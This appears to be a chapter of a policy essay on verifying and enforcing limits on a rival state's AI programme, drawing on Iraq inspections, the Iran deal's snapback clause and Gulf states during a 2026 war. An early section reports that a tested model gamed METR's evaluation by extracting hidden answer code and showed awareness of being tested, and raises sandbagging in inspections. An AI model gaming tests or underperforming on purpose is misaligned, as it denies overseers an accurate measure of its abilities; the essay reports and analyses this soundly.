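### How capable is a rival's AI?

The inspectors in Iraq were looking for physical objects that either existed or did not. A coalition monitoring a rival's AI programme would find some evidence of this kind, because satellites can photograph data centres and power lines, and purchases of advanced chips may leave records. But this evidence shows only how much computing the rival could do. If the rival's researchers found a way to train a system with half the computing, 50,000 chips could do the work of 100,000, with no change visible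 from outside the data centre.

Even experts who can test a model directly may be unable to agree on how capable it is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its "50 per cent time horizon". METR gives a model over 100 software tasks, which take skilled people anywhere from a few minutes to a full day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. From the tasks the model completes, METR estimates the length of task it would complete half the time. A horizon of 11 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 11 hours, not to how long the model can work without stopping.

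GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it also reported the results with those attempts discarded or counted as successes.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
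| As success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the test's reliable range to be useful |

An invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first method therefore puts the estimated horizon below 16 hours, and the other two put it above. The longest tasks have the most influence on a high estimate, and METR had few of them.

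Suppose the target state had built this model and two coalition members had METR's results. The cautious member could cite 11.3 hours, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the work. It could add that this figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the American company Anthropic, so there is no emergency. The hawkish member could cite 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. It could argue that breaking into the test took skill, and that an AI system trying to help its country win a race would have no reason to follow a tester's rules. If time horizons doubled every four months, the two figures would be about a year and a half of progress apart.

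The cautious member has the better argument about AI research, because a model cannot copy the answer to an unsolved problem. The hawkish member has a better one about hacking, since some of the cheating exploited weaknesses in the test's software. But METR called none of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. Partners who argued only about which of the three figures to use would be ignoring this better evidence.

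### Would shared inspectors help?

Shared inspectors could settle some of this disagreement in advance. Before anyone tested the target's model, the members could agree on the tests, how to treat cheating, and what result would justify a response, so that no government could later choose the scoring rule that suited its policy. Each member could also state in writing what evidence would change its mind. Britain tried something similar in March 2003, when it proposed six tests of Iraq's cooperation, but it allowed only ten days for them. France, Germany and Russia objected that the accompanying resolution would still authorise force, and Washington did not want to wait.

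The inspectors would also need far more access than a rival is likely to grant. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company, but it had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential material. METR said that it and OpenAI understood the review as a check for trade secrets, and that the review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A coalition could not base a decision to attack on a report that the target could block.

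A target state could show inspectors an older model, or train its best model to perform badly in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol already showed substantial awareness of when METR was testing it. METR also warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that an outside test before release could not rule this out. If inspectors found no problem, coalition partners would then face the same difficulty as in Iraq, where a government that thought concealment was easy had little reason to believe an inspection that found nothing.

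Inspectors would do better at counting chips and checking how a data centre used them, which is more like the work ElBaradei's team did with physical evidence. But inspectors could not decide what to do about their findings. Chirac and Blair agreed on 14 March 2003 that the Security Council, not the inspectors, should judge whether Iraq had cooperated. The governments on the council had read the same reports and still disagreed, and Washington had a date for the invasion. An AI coalition that wanted its members to rely on shared inspectors would therefore have to forbid them to attack before the inspectors had reported. A member might refuse this condition if it expected the target to succeed within days.

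## The Iran nuclear deal: automatic sanctions and the American exit, 2015–2025

The governments that quarrelled over Iraq never agreed on what to do if inspectors found a breach, or found nothing. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal tried to settle this in advance. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in return. If any of the six countries later decided that Iran was cheating, it could start a process to restore UN sanctions, and Russia and China could not veto their return.

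### How snapback worked

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. Western governments feared that once the UN suspended its sanctions on Iran, Russia and China would block any attempt to restore them, as The Moscow Times (2015) reported during the talks. So the negotiators managed to "flip the veto around", in the words of NPR (2015). The Council would vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, and if that vote failed, they would return. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) set out the procedure, known as snapback:

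1. A participant in the deal tells the Council that it believes there has been "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint. The resolution fails if a permanent member vetoes it or if fewer than nine of the fifteen members support it.
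4. If it fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions come back into force at midnight after the thirtieth day. The process stops if the complaining state reports before then that the problem is solved.

The United States, Britain and France could therefore each restore the sanctions alone, by complaining and then vetoing the resolution. Germany could also complain, but without a veto it needed a permanent member's help or enough votes against the resolution.

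Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, counted seven countries that could end the resolution's main provisions, since Iran was also a participant. The idea of writing a special voting rule for ending a Council measure into the measure itself was older than the deal. Galbraith explained in a guest post for Opinio Juris, *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), that the legal scholar David Caron had once suggested it, and that a lawyer at a permanent member's UN mission had a "quick and dismissive" reaction.

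Russia and China disliked automatic measures, but they accepted this one for ten years. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that his American and Iranian counterparts, John Kerry and Mohammad Javad Zarif, had agreed on it between themselves. He called it a trap, according to China Daily (2025). Iran International reports that hardliners in Iran have long criticised Zarif for accepting it.

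Snapback had two weaknesses from the start. First, it could only restore all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had declared that it would then stop keeping its own commitments, so a participant could punish a small breach only by risking the whole deal. The second weakness was commercial. Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that opposed the deal, argued in *The key to Obama Iran deal might not actually work* that Western companies would have returned to Iran by the time it cheated, so governments would be sanctioning their own firms. The resolution reduced this problem by protecting contracts signed before the sanctions returned, but this also weakened the threat to Iran.

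### Which voting rule reduces which fear?

Snapback let one member act for the whole coalition, while NATO's rule in 2003 let one member block everyone else. A hypothetical coalition of ten members, each deciding independently, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that when the target breaks the rules, each member has a 10 per cent chance of blocking action because it doubts the evidence or fears retaliation. When the target has done nothing wrong, each member has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the target broke the rules.

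If all ten members must agree, the chance that they act against a real breach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If any one member can trigger action, the chance of a false trigger is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The weighted rule in the table gives the largest member five votes and the other nine one each, and requires eight of the fourteen votes for action.

| Rule | Chance of action after a real breach | Chance of action with no breach | Whom it reassures |
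|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 35% | Almost zero | Members that fear entrapment |
| Six of ten agree | 99.8% | About 3 in a million | Most members, but not a minority that expects to lose votes |
| Weighted votes | 98% | 0.04% | The largest member, which needs only three partners |
| Any two agree | Almost 100% | 9% | Members that fear abandonment, if they have one reliable partner |
| Any one decides | Almost 100% | 40% | The member that most fears abandonment |

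Majority voting looks excellent here mainly because the members make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on one source that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, as several governments relied on Curveball before the Iraq war, the chance of a false trigger would be 5 per cent under every rule. And if a shared fear of retaliation made all ten block action 10 per cent of the time, the coalition would act after 90 per cent of real breaches under every rule.

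A majority can also outvote the member that will suffer most. Under the six-of-ten rule, a host state might vote against a strike and still have missiles hit its airfield. A coalition might therefore set a low threshold for penalties it can reverse, such as sanctions, since a false alarm that stops chip shipments for a month does much less harm than one that destroys a power plant. For attacks, it might give a separate veto to any state whose territory would be used.

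### Why the United States left

On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its own sanctions. Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel had travelled to Washington two weeks earlier to ask him to stay, and European diplomats had spent months looking for extra commitments that might satisfy him. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

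Trump objected mostly to what the deal left out. It did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups, and critics said sanctions relief would help pay for both. Israel had recently revealed stolen Iranian archives which indicated that Iran had lied about its past work on weapons. The most serious objection concerned expiry dates. Mosaic's *Don't Let Iran Renew Its Quest for Deadly Weapons* (2020) complained that the restrictions would lapse in steps until none remained in 2030. That is slightly overstated, since the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level ran until early 2031. But a government that expected Iran to wait for the limits to expire could reasonably prefer a confrontation while Iran was still weak.

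The American exit neither produced a stricter deal nor kept Iran's nuclear programme small, and either result could have justified it. Davenport (2020), in *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*, noted that the pressure had not yet brought new negotiations, its stated aim. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limit. Supporters of the exit can reply that Iran took its largest step, to 60 per cent, in 2021, when Joe Biden was trying to revive the deal and enforcing sanctions less strictly. But the limits that Washington gave up in 2018 would still have applied then.

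The American defection damaged the coalition because the United States also punished those who stayed. Under its secondary sanctions, a European company that did business with Iran could lose access to American banks and customers. The EU forbade its companies to comply, but most of them had far more business in the United States than in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a gas project worth several billion dollars, and other large firms left too. European governments still supported the deal, but they could no longer deliver the trade that Iran had expected from it.

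### A European channel for trade

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to let firms trade with Iran without banks having to transfer money to or from the country. Suppose a German firm sells an Iranian hospital €1 million of medical equipment, and an Italian firm buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would have the Italian buyer pay the German seller, and a matching company in Iran would have the hospital pay the pistachio grower.

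This could work only if Europe's imports from Iran roughly matched its exports, but Europe bought little from Iran once it stopped buying oil. Firms also feared that Washington would punish them for using the channel. INSTEX completed its only transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing further deals, while Iran had long complained that the Europeans would not stand up to Washington.

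INSTEX was an attempt to hedge, and it failed largely because private companies had to bear the risk. An AI coalition might have the same difficulty if a powerful member left but still controlled the chips, cloud services or payments that the other members' companies depended on.

### Iran's breaches, one step at a time

Iran waited a year after the American exit before announcing, in May 2019, that it would reduce its compliance. It gave the Europeans 60 days to restore the benefits it had lost. In July it exceeded the deal's limits of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 3.67 per cent enrichment. It dropped limits on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges.

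Iran's gradual approach put pressure on the Europeans without giving them one large breach to punish. Inspectors were still working in the country, and Iran said it could reverse every step if it received the promised trade. On 14 January 2020 the three governments began the deal's dispute procedure, which passes a complaint from officials to foreign ministers before it reaches the Council. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, they extended the discussion nine days later, and then indefinitely in February.

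Germany's defence minister confirmed that Washington had threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars if the three did not begin that procedure. European diplomats said they had already decided to begin it. Whether or not the threat changed their decision, it gave them reason to fear that every step against Iran would become part of an American campaign they had opposed.

### The American claim of 2020

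A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020. On 14 August the United States asked the Security Council to extend it, and only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Russia and China voted against, while Britain, France, Germany and eight others abstained. The three European countries were worried about the embargo ending, but Britain said it would not support snapback, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Iran Arms Embargo Extension*. Six days later the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, invoked snapback anyway.

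In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, American officials argued that the United States could still use the deal's enforcement clause after leaving the deal. They noted that Resolution 2231 listed the United States by name among the participants, and argued that leaving a non-binding political agreement could not change a Council resolution. The deal also had no procedure for withdrawal. Dubowitz's foundation, FDD (2020), had recommended snapback that July because Russia and China could not block it.

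The Europeans replied in the *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (2020), published by the UK government, that the United States had "ceased to be a participant" in 2018, so its complaint was "incapable of having legal effect". Trump himself had referred to ending American participation in his 2018 order. John Bolton, his national security adviser at the time, intensely disliked the deal, but he also thought the United States could not leave it and still claim a participant's rights. Davenport reported that he called the argument "too cute by half".

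The American reading had some support in the text, but the other governments refused to begin the process. According to USIP, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members sent letters about the claim. *UN security council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran* (Lederer, 2020) reports that on 25 August the Council's president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, said there was no consensus and he could take no further action. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other country ignored this, and Biden's administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

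Snapback kept any country from vetoing the return of sanctions after a complaint, but it did not settle who could decide whether a complaint was valid. A coalition could avoid a similar dispute by stating that a member loses the right to trigger sanctions when it leaves or stops keeping its own commitments. The second condition might cause new disputes, because the target and its supporters would accuse every complainant of some violation.

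### The European use of 2025

By the summer of 2025 the Europeans faced a deadline, because Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October and snapback would expire with it. Iran had enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limits, and since the Israeli and American strikes in June inspectors could not account for its most highly enriched material. In July, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran resumed negotiations, complied with its obligations to inspectors and addressed their concerns about the uranium. Iran did not satisfy them, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). On 28 August they invoked snapback, "each acting individually", as the notification from the E3 (2025) says. (E3 is the usual name for the three governments.)

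On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension to allow more time for talks, pointing out that Iran had signed a new agreement with inspectors on 9 September. France answered that Iran still would not say where some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. The extension failed by the same margin on 26 September, and under the 2015 resolution the sanctions returned at the end of the next day.

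According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia and China argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so could not enforce it. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) added that the Europeans had not followed the deal's dispute procedure. The British representative replied that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance.

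The Europeans had a better claim to restore sanctions than Washington had in 2020, because they had never left the deal. But Russia and China could still obstruct the sanctions after losing the votes. By March 2026 they were blocking the appointment of a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to a United States complaint reported in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. In September they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts meant to monitor violations. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain insisted that the veto did not affect the sanctions themselves. That may be true in law, but the Council has no working committee or expert panel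 to report who is breaking them.

Dubowitz warned in 2015, in comments quoted by USA Today, that Russia and China would resist snapback and that European governments would be just as hard to win over once their companies were trading with Iran. He was right about Russia and China, but by 2025 European companies had little trade with Iran left to lose, partly because American sanctions had driven them out.

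The record also suggests that a member may leave a power it can use alone unused if it fears the consequences. This would correct the worked example, which treats a one-member trigger mainly as a source of false alarms. Iran's breaches were public from 2019, but the Europeans waited six years to use snapback. They expected it to end the deal and feared that Iran would respond by expelling inspectors or speeding up its programme. The United States was readier to use it in 2020 because it had already left the deal.

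### Were the Europeans abandoned or dragged along?

There is good evidence for abandonment. The United States withdrew from a joint agreement over the Europeans' objections and penalised European companies for keeping to it. The Europeans had counted on American sanctions relief to keep Iran in the deal, and had nothing to replace that relief with.

Their fear of entrapment is harder to separate from this. The three governments did not want to help an American campaign that might end in war or in the collapse of Iran's government, and the tariff threat of 2020 showed that the United States might punish them for refusing. Their companies had already in effect joined the campaign by leaving Iran. But the Europeans fought no war in these years, so it is more accurate to say that the United States coerced them into applying part of its sanctions than that it entrapped them.

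The Europeans could have moved closer to Washington and demanded more from Iran to prevent further abandonment, but to avoid entrapment they had to keep their distance and preserve the deal. They did some of each, which may explain why they satisfied neither the United States nor Iran. In 2020 Pompeo accused them of choosing to "side with ayatollahs", so American officials evidently felt abandoned too. In 2025 Iran's foreign minister told the Council that the United States had betrayed diplomacy and that the Europeans had buried it.

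The European decision to trigger snapback in 2025 fits Europe's own interests better than it fits a late surrender to American pressure, although Washington welcomed it. The clause was about to expire, and Britain, France and Germany would have lost their only veto-proof power over Iran within weeks. They had also offered to postpone the decision. In 2020, when they still hoped to save the deal, they had refused to act against Iran.

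The deal gave the Europeans no remedy against Washington. Snapback could restore sanctions on Iran but could not penalise a partner that left without cause. A coalition worried about abandonment would also need to bind its own members, for example by requiring a year's notice before leaving and forbidding sanctions on companies that keep to the agreement, with a penalty for breaking these rules. The strongest member would be the least likely to accept such terms, and the others might admit it anyway because they could do little without it.

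### What would a trigger for AI measure?

The Iran deal could set simple numerical limits because physicists know how uranium becomes a bomb. The limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment together kept it about a year from having enough material for one weapon. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, so a coalition would have to choose a trigger that only roughly indicates danger.

Computing power is the easiest candidate to monitor, but the same amount of it produces more capability each year. Suppose a coalition limits each training run to 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods each year halve the computing needed to build a given system. Three years later, a developer could build a system that the limit was meant to prevent with an eighth of the permitted computing. The coalition could apply snapback's reversed default to the limit itself, so that it halved every year unless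 six of the ten members voted to keep it unchanged. But a lower limit would cover a larger number of ordinary companies and laboratories, and members that sold chips to them would have more reason to object.

Test scores measure what the coalition cares about more directly, but they go out of date too. Once every leading system scores near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous one. A developer may also train its system on similar questions. The coalition could write new tests every six months, but then the members would argue over how hard to make them, because an easy test would trigger penalties sooner. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much could depend on a scoring rule.

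A third kind of trigger would be the target's conduct, such as turning away inspectors, running an undeclared data centre or failing to account for 10,000 chips. These violations would stay meaningful as AI methods improved, and inspectors could establish them without judging how capable a system was. But a target might avoid all of them and still make a dangerous discovery with its declared chips. So a coalition would probably need automatic penalties for conduct, and a slower process in which experts and then governments judged capability.

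Under Resolution 2231, the complaining government certified the breach itself, since its own belief that one had occurred was enough to start the 30 days. This method is fast, and no rival can obstruct it, but the other members may refuse to accept the result. Inspectors would be more credible certifiers. They documented Iran's excess uranium for years, and hardly anyone outside Iran disputed their measurements. Iran nevertheless told the Council in September 2025 that it had not breached the deal, because it regarded its steps as a lawful response to the American exit. China also said that the exit had left Iran no choice.

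Inspectors cannot settle an argument of that kind, so the agreement would have to. For example, if a member breaks its promises first, the agreement could allow the target to suspend an equivalent commitment but require it to keep admitting inspectors. It could also require two members to endorse a complaint before penalties begin, which in the worked example cuts the chance of a false trigger from 40 to 9 per cent. And it would need to appoint the monitoring staff in advance and fund them for several years, so that members who lost the vote could not leave the sanctions unmonitored.

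The timing would also have to change. Thirty days was a reasonable delay for Iran, whose programme had taken years to grow. If a target turned inspectors away from a data centre whose next system might be ready in two weeks, the coalition could stop chip deliveries and cloud access on the first day and vote afterwards. The hawkish member would get an immediate response, and its partners could still reverse the penalty if the target let inspectors in.

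## The Gulf states between Iran and the United States, 2019–2026

Britain, France and Germany risked losing trade when they disagreed with Washington over Iran, but the Arab monarchies across the Gulf from Iran had their oil plants and cities at stake. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman all cooperate with American forces and are within range of Iranian missiles. They had little influence over whether the United States fought Iran, but they could expect to suffer if it did.

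### Abqaiq

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit the Abqaiq processing plant and the Khurais oil field in Saudi Arabia. Abqaiq, which makes crude oil safe to ship, could handle 7 million barrels a day. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities* puts the lost output at 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half of Saudi production and about 5 per cent of world supply. Oil prices rose by about 14 per cent on the next trading day. According to CSIS, no earlier event had taken so much oil off the market in a single day.

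The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that Saudi Arabia was fighting in Yemen, claimed responsibility for the attack. American and Saudi officials blamed Iran, which denied it. According to a description of American satellite images quoted by Offshore Technology, the damage was on the west-northwest side of the targets. This counted against the Houthi claim because Yemen lies to the south.

After the attack on Saudi Arabia, Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded depending on verification". Two days after the attack, Knights (2019) described it in *A Credibility Test for U.S.-Saudi Defense Relations and Iran Deterrence* as a test of whether the Saudis could rely on Washington. Washington sent more troops, sped up arms deliveries and imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank, but did not launch an air strike. Officials later told Reuters about a secret cyberattack on Iran's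 ability to spread propaganda. Trump said that the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not the United States, and that he had not promised to protect the Saudis.

The attack on Abqaiq gave Saudi leaders reason to fear both entrapment and abandonment. Iran was under severe American sanctions, and if it was behind the attack, it was probably retaliating for them against an American partner. The United States then declined to fight on Saudi Arabia's behalf. Saudi leaders had themselves encouraged Trump to put pressure on Iran, however, so the attack was not a clear case of entrapment.

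### Why Saudi Arabia and the UAE turned to Tehran

Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Iran in January 2016, after protesters stormed its embassy in Tehran. Soon after the Abqaiq attack, it reached a partial ceasefire with the Houthis. Saudi and Iranian officials began talks in Baghdad in April 2021 and held five rounds there over the next year. On 10 March 2023, in Beijing, the two governments agreed to reopen their embassies within two months, stay out of each other's internal affairs and revive a 2001 security agreement.

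The UAE began easing tensions with Iran earlier. When four tankers were damaged off its coast in May 2019, Pompeo blamed Iran, but the UAE avoided naming a culprit. That summer it withdrew many of its troops from Yemen and sent coastguard officials to Tehran. Its national security adviser visited Iran in December 2021, and its ambassador returned to Tehran in 2022.

If fear of abandonment drove this change, the two governments should have approached Iran after Washington failed to protect them. The UAE approached Iran before Abqaiq, but Trump had already called off a strike in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. The Saudi talks started 19 months after Abqaiq, a long delay, but only two months after President Joe Biden ended American support for Saudi offensives in Yemen, which gave the Saudis a new reason to doubt American help.

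Economic aims explain the timing less well. Saudi Arabia announced Vision 2030, its plan to attract investors and reduce its dependence on oil, in April 2016, and then confronted Iran for three more years. Mohammed bin Salman, the prince behind the plan, said in 2017 that the kingdom would work to have the battle fought inside Iran. He had an economic reason to want calm during that whole period. After the Abqaiq attack, he also knew that an enemy could easily frighten investors away and that the United States might not respond to an attack.

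The Saudis hoped for Iran's help with the war in Yemen. They could not win it, and the Houthis had been attacking Saudi cities with Iranian weapons. American and Saudi officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Iran had agreed to stop supplying those weapons as part of the Beijing agreement. But when the Saudis signed, a truce had already largely held in Yemen since April 2022.

In the same month as the Beijing agreement, newspapers reported that Saudi Arabia wanted an American defence pledge in return for recognising Israel. This is good evidence that Saudi Arabia feared abandonment, because a government that doubts its protector has reason to ask for a firmer promise and to improve relations with its enemy in case the promise fails. The war in Yemen and the economy gave Saudi Arabia other reasons to value an agreement with Iran, but they do not explain the request to Washington. Better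 relations with Iran might also have kept Saudi Arabia out of an American or Israeli war, so a government that feared entrapment could have sought them too.

### Promises of neutrality

That policy was tested in 2026. In January, as Trump sent warships toward the Gulf, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised that the UAE would not let its airspace, territory or waters be used to attack Iran and would provide no logistical support for an attack (*UAE Reaffirms Commitment to Not Allowing Its Airspace, Territory or Waters*, 2026). A day later, Mohammed bin Salman, by then crown prince, told Iran's president that Saudi Arabia would not allow its airspace or territory to be used for military action, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia will not allow airspace to be used for attack* (2026).

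Iran could not easily check these promises. The UAE hosted thousands of American personnel at al-Dhafra air base (Al Arabiya English, *UAE says it will not allow attacks on Iran from its soil*, 2026). Iranian commanders might detect aircraft leaving the base, but they would struggle to tell a tanker refuelling bombers from one supporting a defensive patrol.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran began firing on the Gulf states the same day. Iranian officials said they were aiming at American forces and interests, and that any country that let attackers use its territory was a legitimate target. Missiles and drones also hit airports, hotels, ports and refineries. The launch figures below are reported totals and cover only the first weeks.

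| State | Missiles and drones | Some of the damage | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 342 missiles and 1,699 drones by 18 March | Two Amazon data centres; an aluminium plant that could take a year to repair | It had secretly struck Iran, and was also discussing ways to restore stability |
| Saudi Arabia | At least 38 missiles and 435 drones by 18 March | The Ras Tanura refinery, which reopened on 13 March; the American embassy | It had secretly struck Iran, and was fighting the Houthis |
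| Kuwait | 237 missiles and 445 drones by 10 March | The international airport; a power station's fuel tank | It was facing new drone attacks and preparing to host a joint Gulf force |
| Bahrain | 132 missiles and 234 drones by 18 March | A refinery; a third Amazon data centre | It was under repeated Iranian attack |
| Qatar | 203 missiles and 87 drones by 18 March | Al Udeid air base; food warehouses | It was seeking a settlement and signing new defence agreements |
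| Oman | Mostly drones, in much smaller numbers | The ports of Duqm and Salalah | It wanted Iran included in regional security arrangements |

Iran struck even Oman, which had carried messages between Washington and Tehran. According to *Iran has struck 14 Middle Eastern nations since the war began* (Grinstein, 2026), Iran had struck 14 countries by late July, many of which had been on friendly terms with it.

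Before the war, the Gulf governments feared that the United States would start one, and they urged diplomacy. By mid-March, some wanted Washington to keep fighting until it had seriously weakened Iran's forces. They now feared that it would stop too soon and leave an angry Iran still able to attack them.

Some Gulf states also struck back. The Saudi air force secretly attacked Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and missile and drone launch sites in Iran. The UAE also carried out secret strikes, and Kuwait and Bahrain reportedly attacked Iran as well. Secrecy allowed the Saudis and Emiratis to retaliate without publicly joining the American campaign, but it lasted only a couple of months, until the *Wall Street Journal* reported their strikes in May.

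### The strike that Trump postponed

A ceasefire began on 8 April. In mid-May Trump said he had postponed a new attack because the leaders of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had asked him to wait while negotiations continued. According to International Business Times UK's *Major Setback for US*, the Saudis and Emiratis had also refused to let American forces use their territory or airspace for strikes, which left planners with longer and riskier routes.

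The Gulf states had good reason to want a delay, because another round of Iranian retaliation would have met much weaker defences. American analysts had estimated in late March that the UAE and Kuwait had used about 75 per cent of their Patriot interceptors, and Bahrain as much as 87 per cent.

Most of the evidence that the Gulf states' request stopped the attack comes from Trump. He may have had other reasons to wait, and a request from allies is a convenient explanation for not carrying out a strike he had threatened. But the Gulf states' refusal to allow the use of bases on their territory would have strengthened the request, because it made an attack harder as well as less welcome.

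### The war from June to December

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. In September the Houthis began a new offensive in Yemen, and in October they launched a wave of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had therefore lost the calm it had had both with Iran and on its southern border.

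In mid-November Iran attacked radars at two air bases in Bahrain with drones, and said one of the attacks was a response to American drones entering its airspace. American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, and the next day Bahrain reported more Iranian attacks while Kuwait's air defences engaged hostile drones, according to Gulf News' *Middle East War* (2026). On 19 November a Houthi missile damaged the tallest building in Riyadh, according to The New Arab's *Trump ’not rushing’ Iran decision; Houthis strike Riyadh tower*.

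The Gulf states meanwhile looked for more protectors. Pakistan, which had signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia in 2025, sent troops and fighter jets there after the April ceasefire. In November the Gulf states decided to base joint forces in Kuwait (Arab News, *Gulf states to base joint forces in Kuwait after Iranian attacks*, 2026), and Qatar signed a defence pact with Turkey (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and colleagues, *US-Iran war*, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence cooperation agreement on 30 November, a marked change from 2017 to 2021, when the Saudis led a blockade of Qatar partly over its ties with Iran.

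The Gulf states also continued their diplomacy. Khaleej Times' *Six Arab countries step up diplomatic contacts as Gulf tensions rise* (2026) describes calls on 17 November in which ministers from the UAE, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, Jordan and Egypt discussed how to reduce tensions. Oman wanted the region's governments to run their own security arrangements, with Iran taking part if it showed restraint, according to Gulf News' *US/Israel-Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force behind most of the attacks, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met their conditions.

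Diplomacy had achieved little by early December. Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, and Houthi media reported Saudi strikes on several Yemeni cities, though the Saudi-led coalition had not confirmed them (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026, *Middle East conflict*).

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE that belonged to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The attacks were probably the first deliberate bombing of commercial data centres in a war.

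The strikes damaged buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate clusters of data centres, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. This protection failed because the strikes hit several zones. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS admitted that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

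Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahraini site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody outside the companies and the armed forces knows whether any of that work ran in the Gulf. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors, use up air defences and disrupt ordinary life.

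After the attacks, another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included sites belonging to AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's Bahraini region had been offline since April, so the additional effect of this attack is unclear.

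In March, Iran had accused Amazon of helping American forces. In July, the Guards instead called the strike a response to American attacks on construction sites and civilian areas, according to Карташов (2026), in *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*, a report in Russia's state newspaper. Iran could now destroy an American company's building in retaliation for its own losses, regardless of what the computers inside were used for.

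### What it means to host another country's AI

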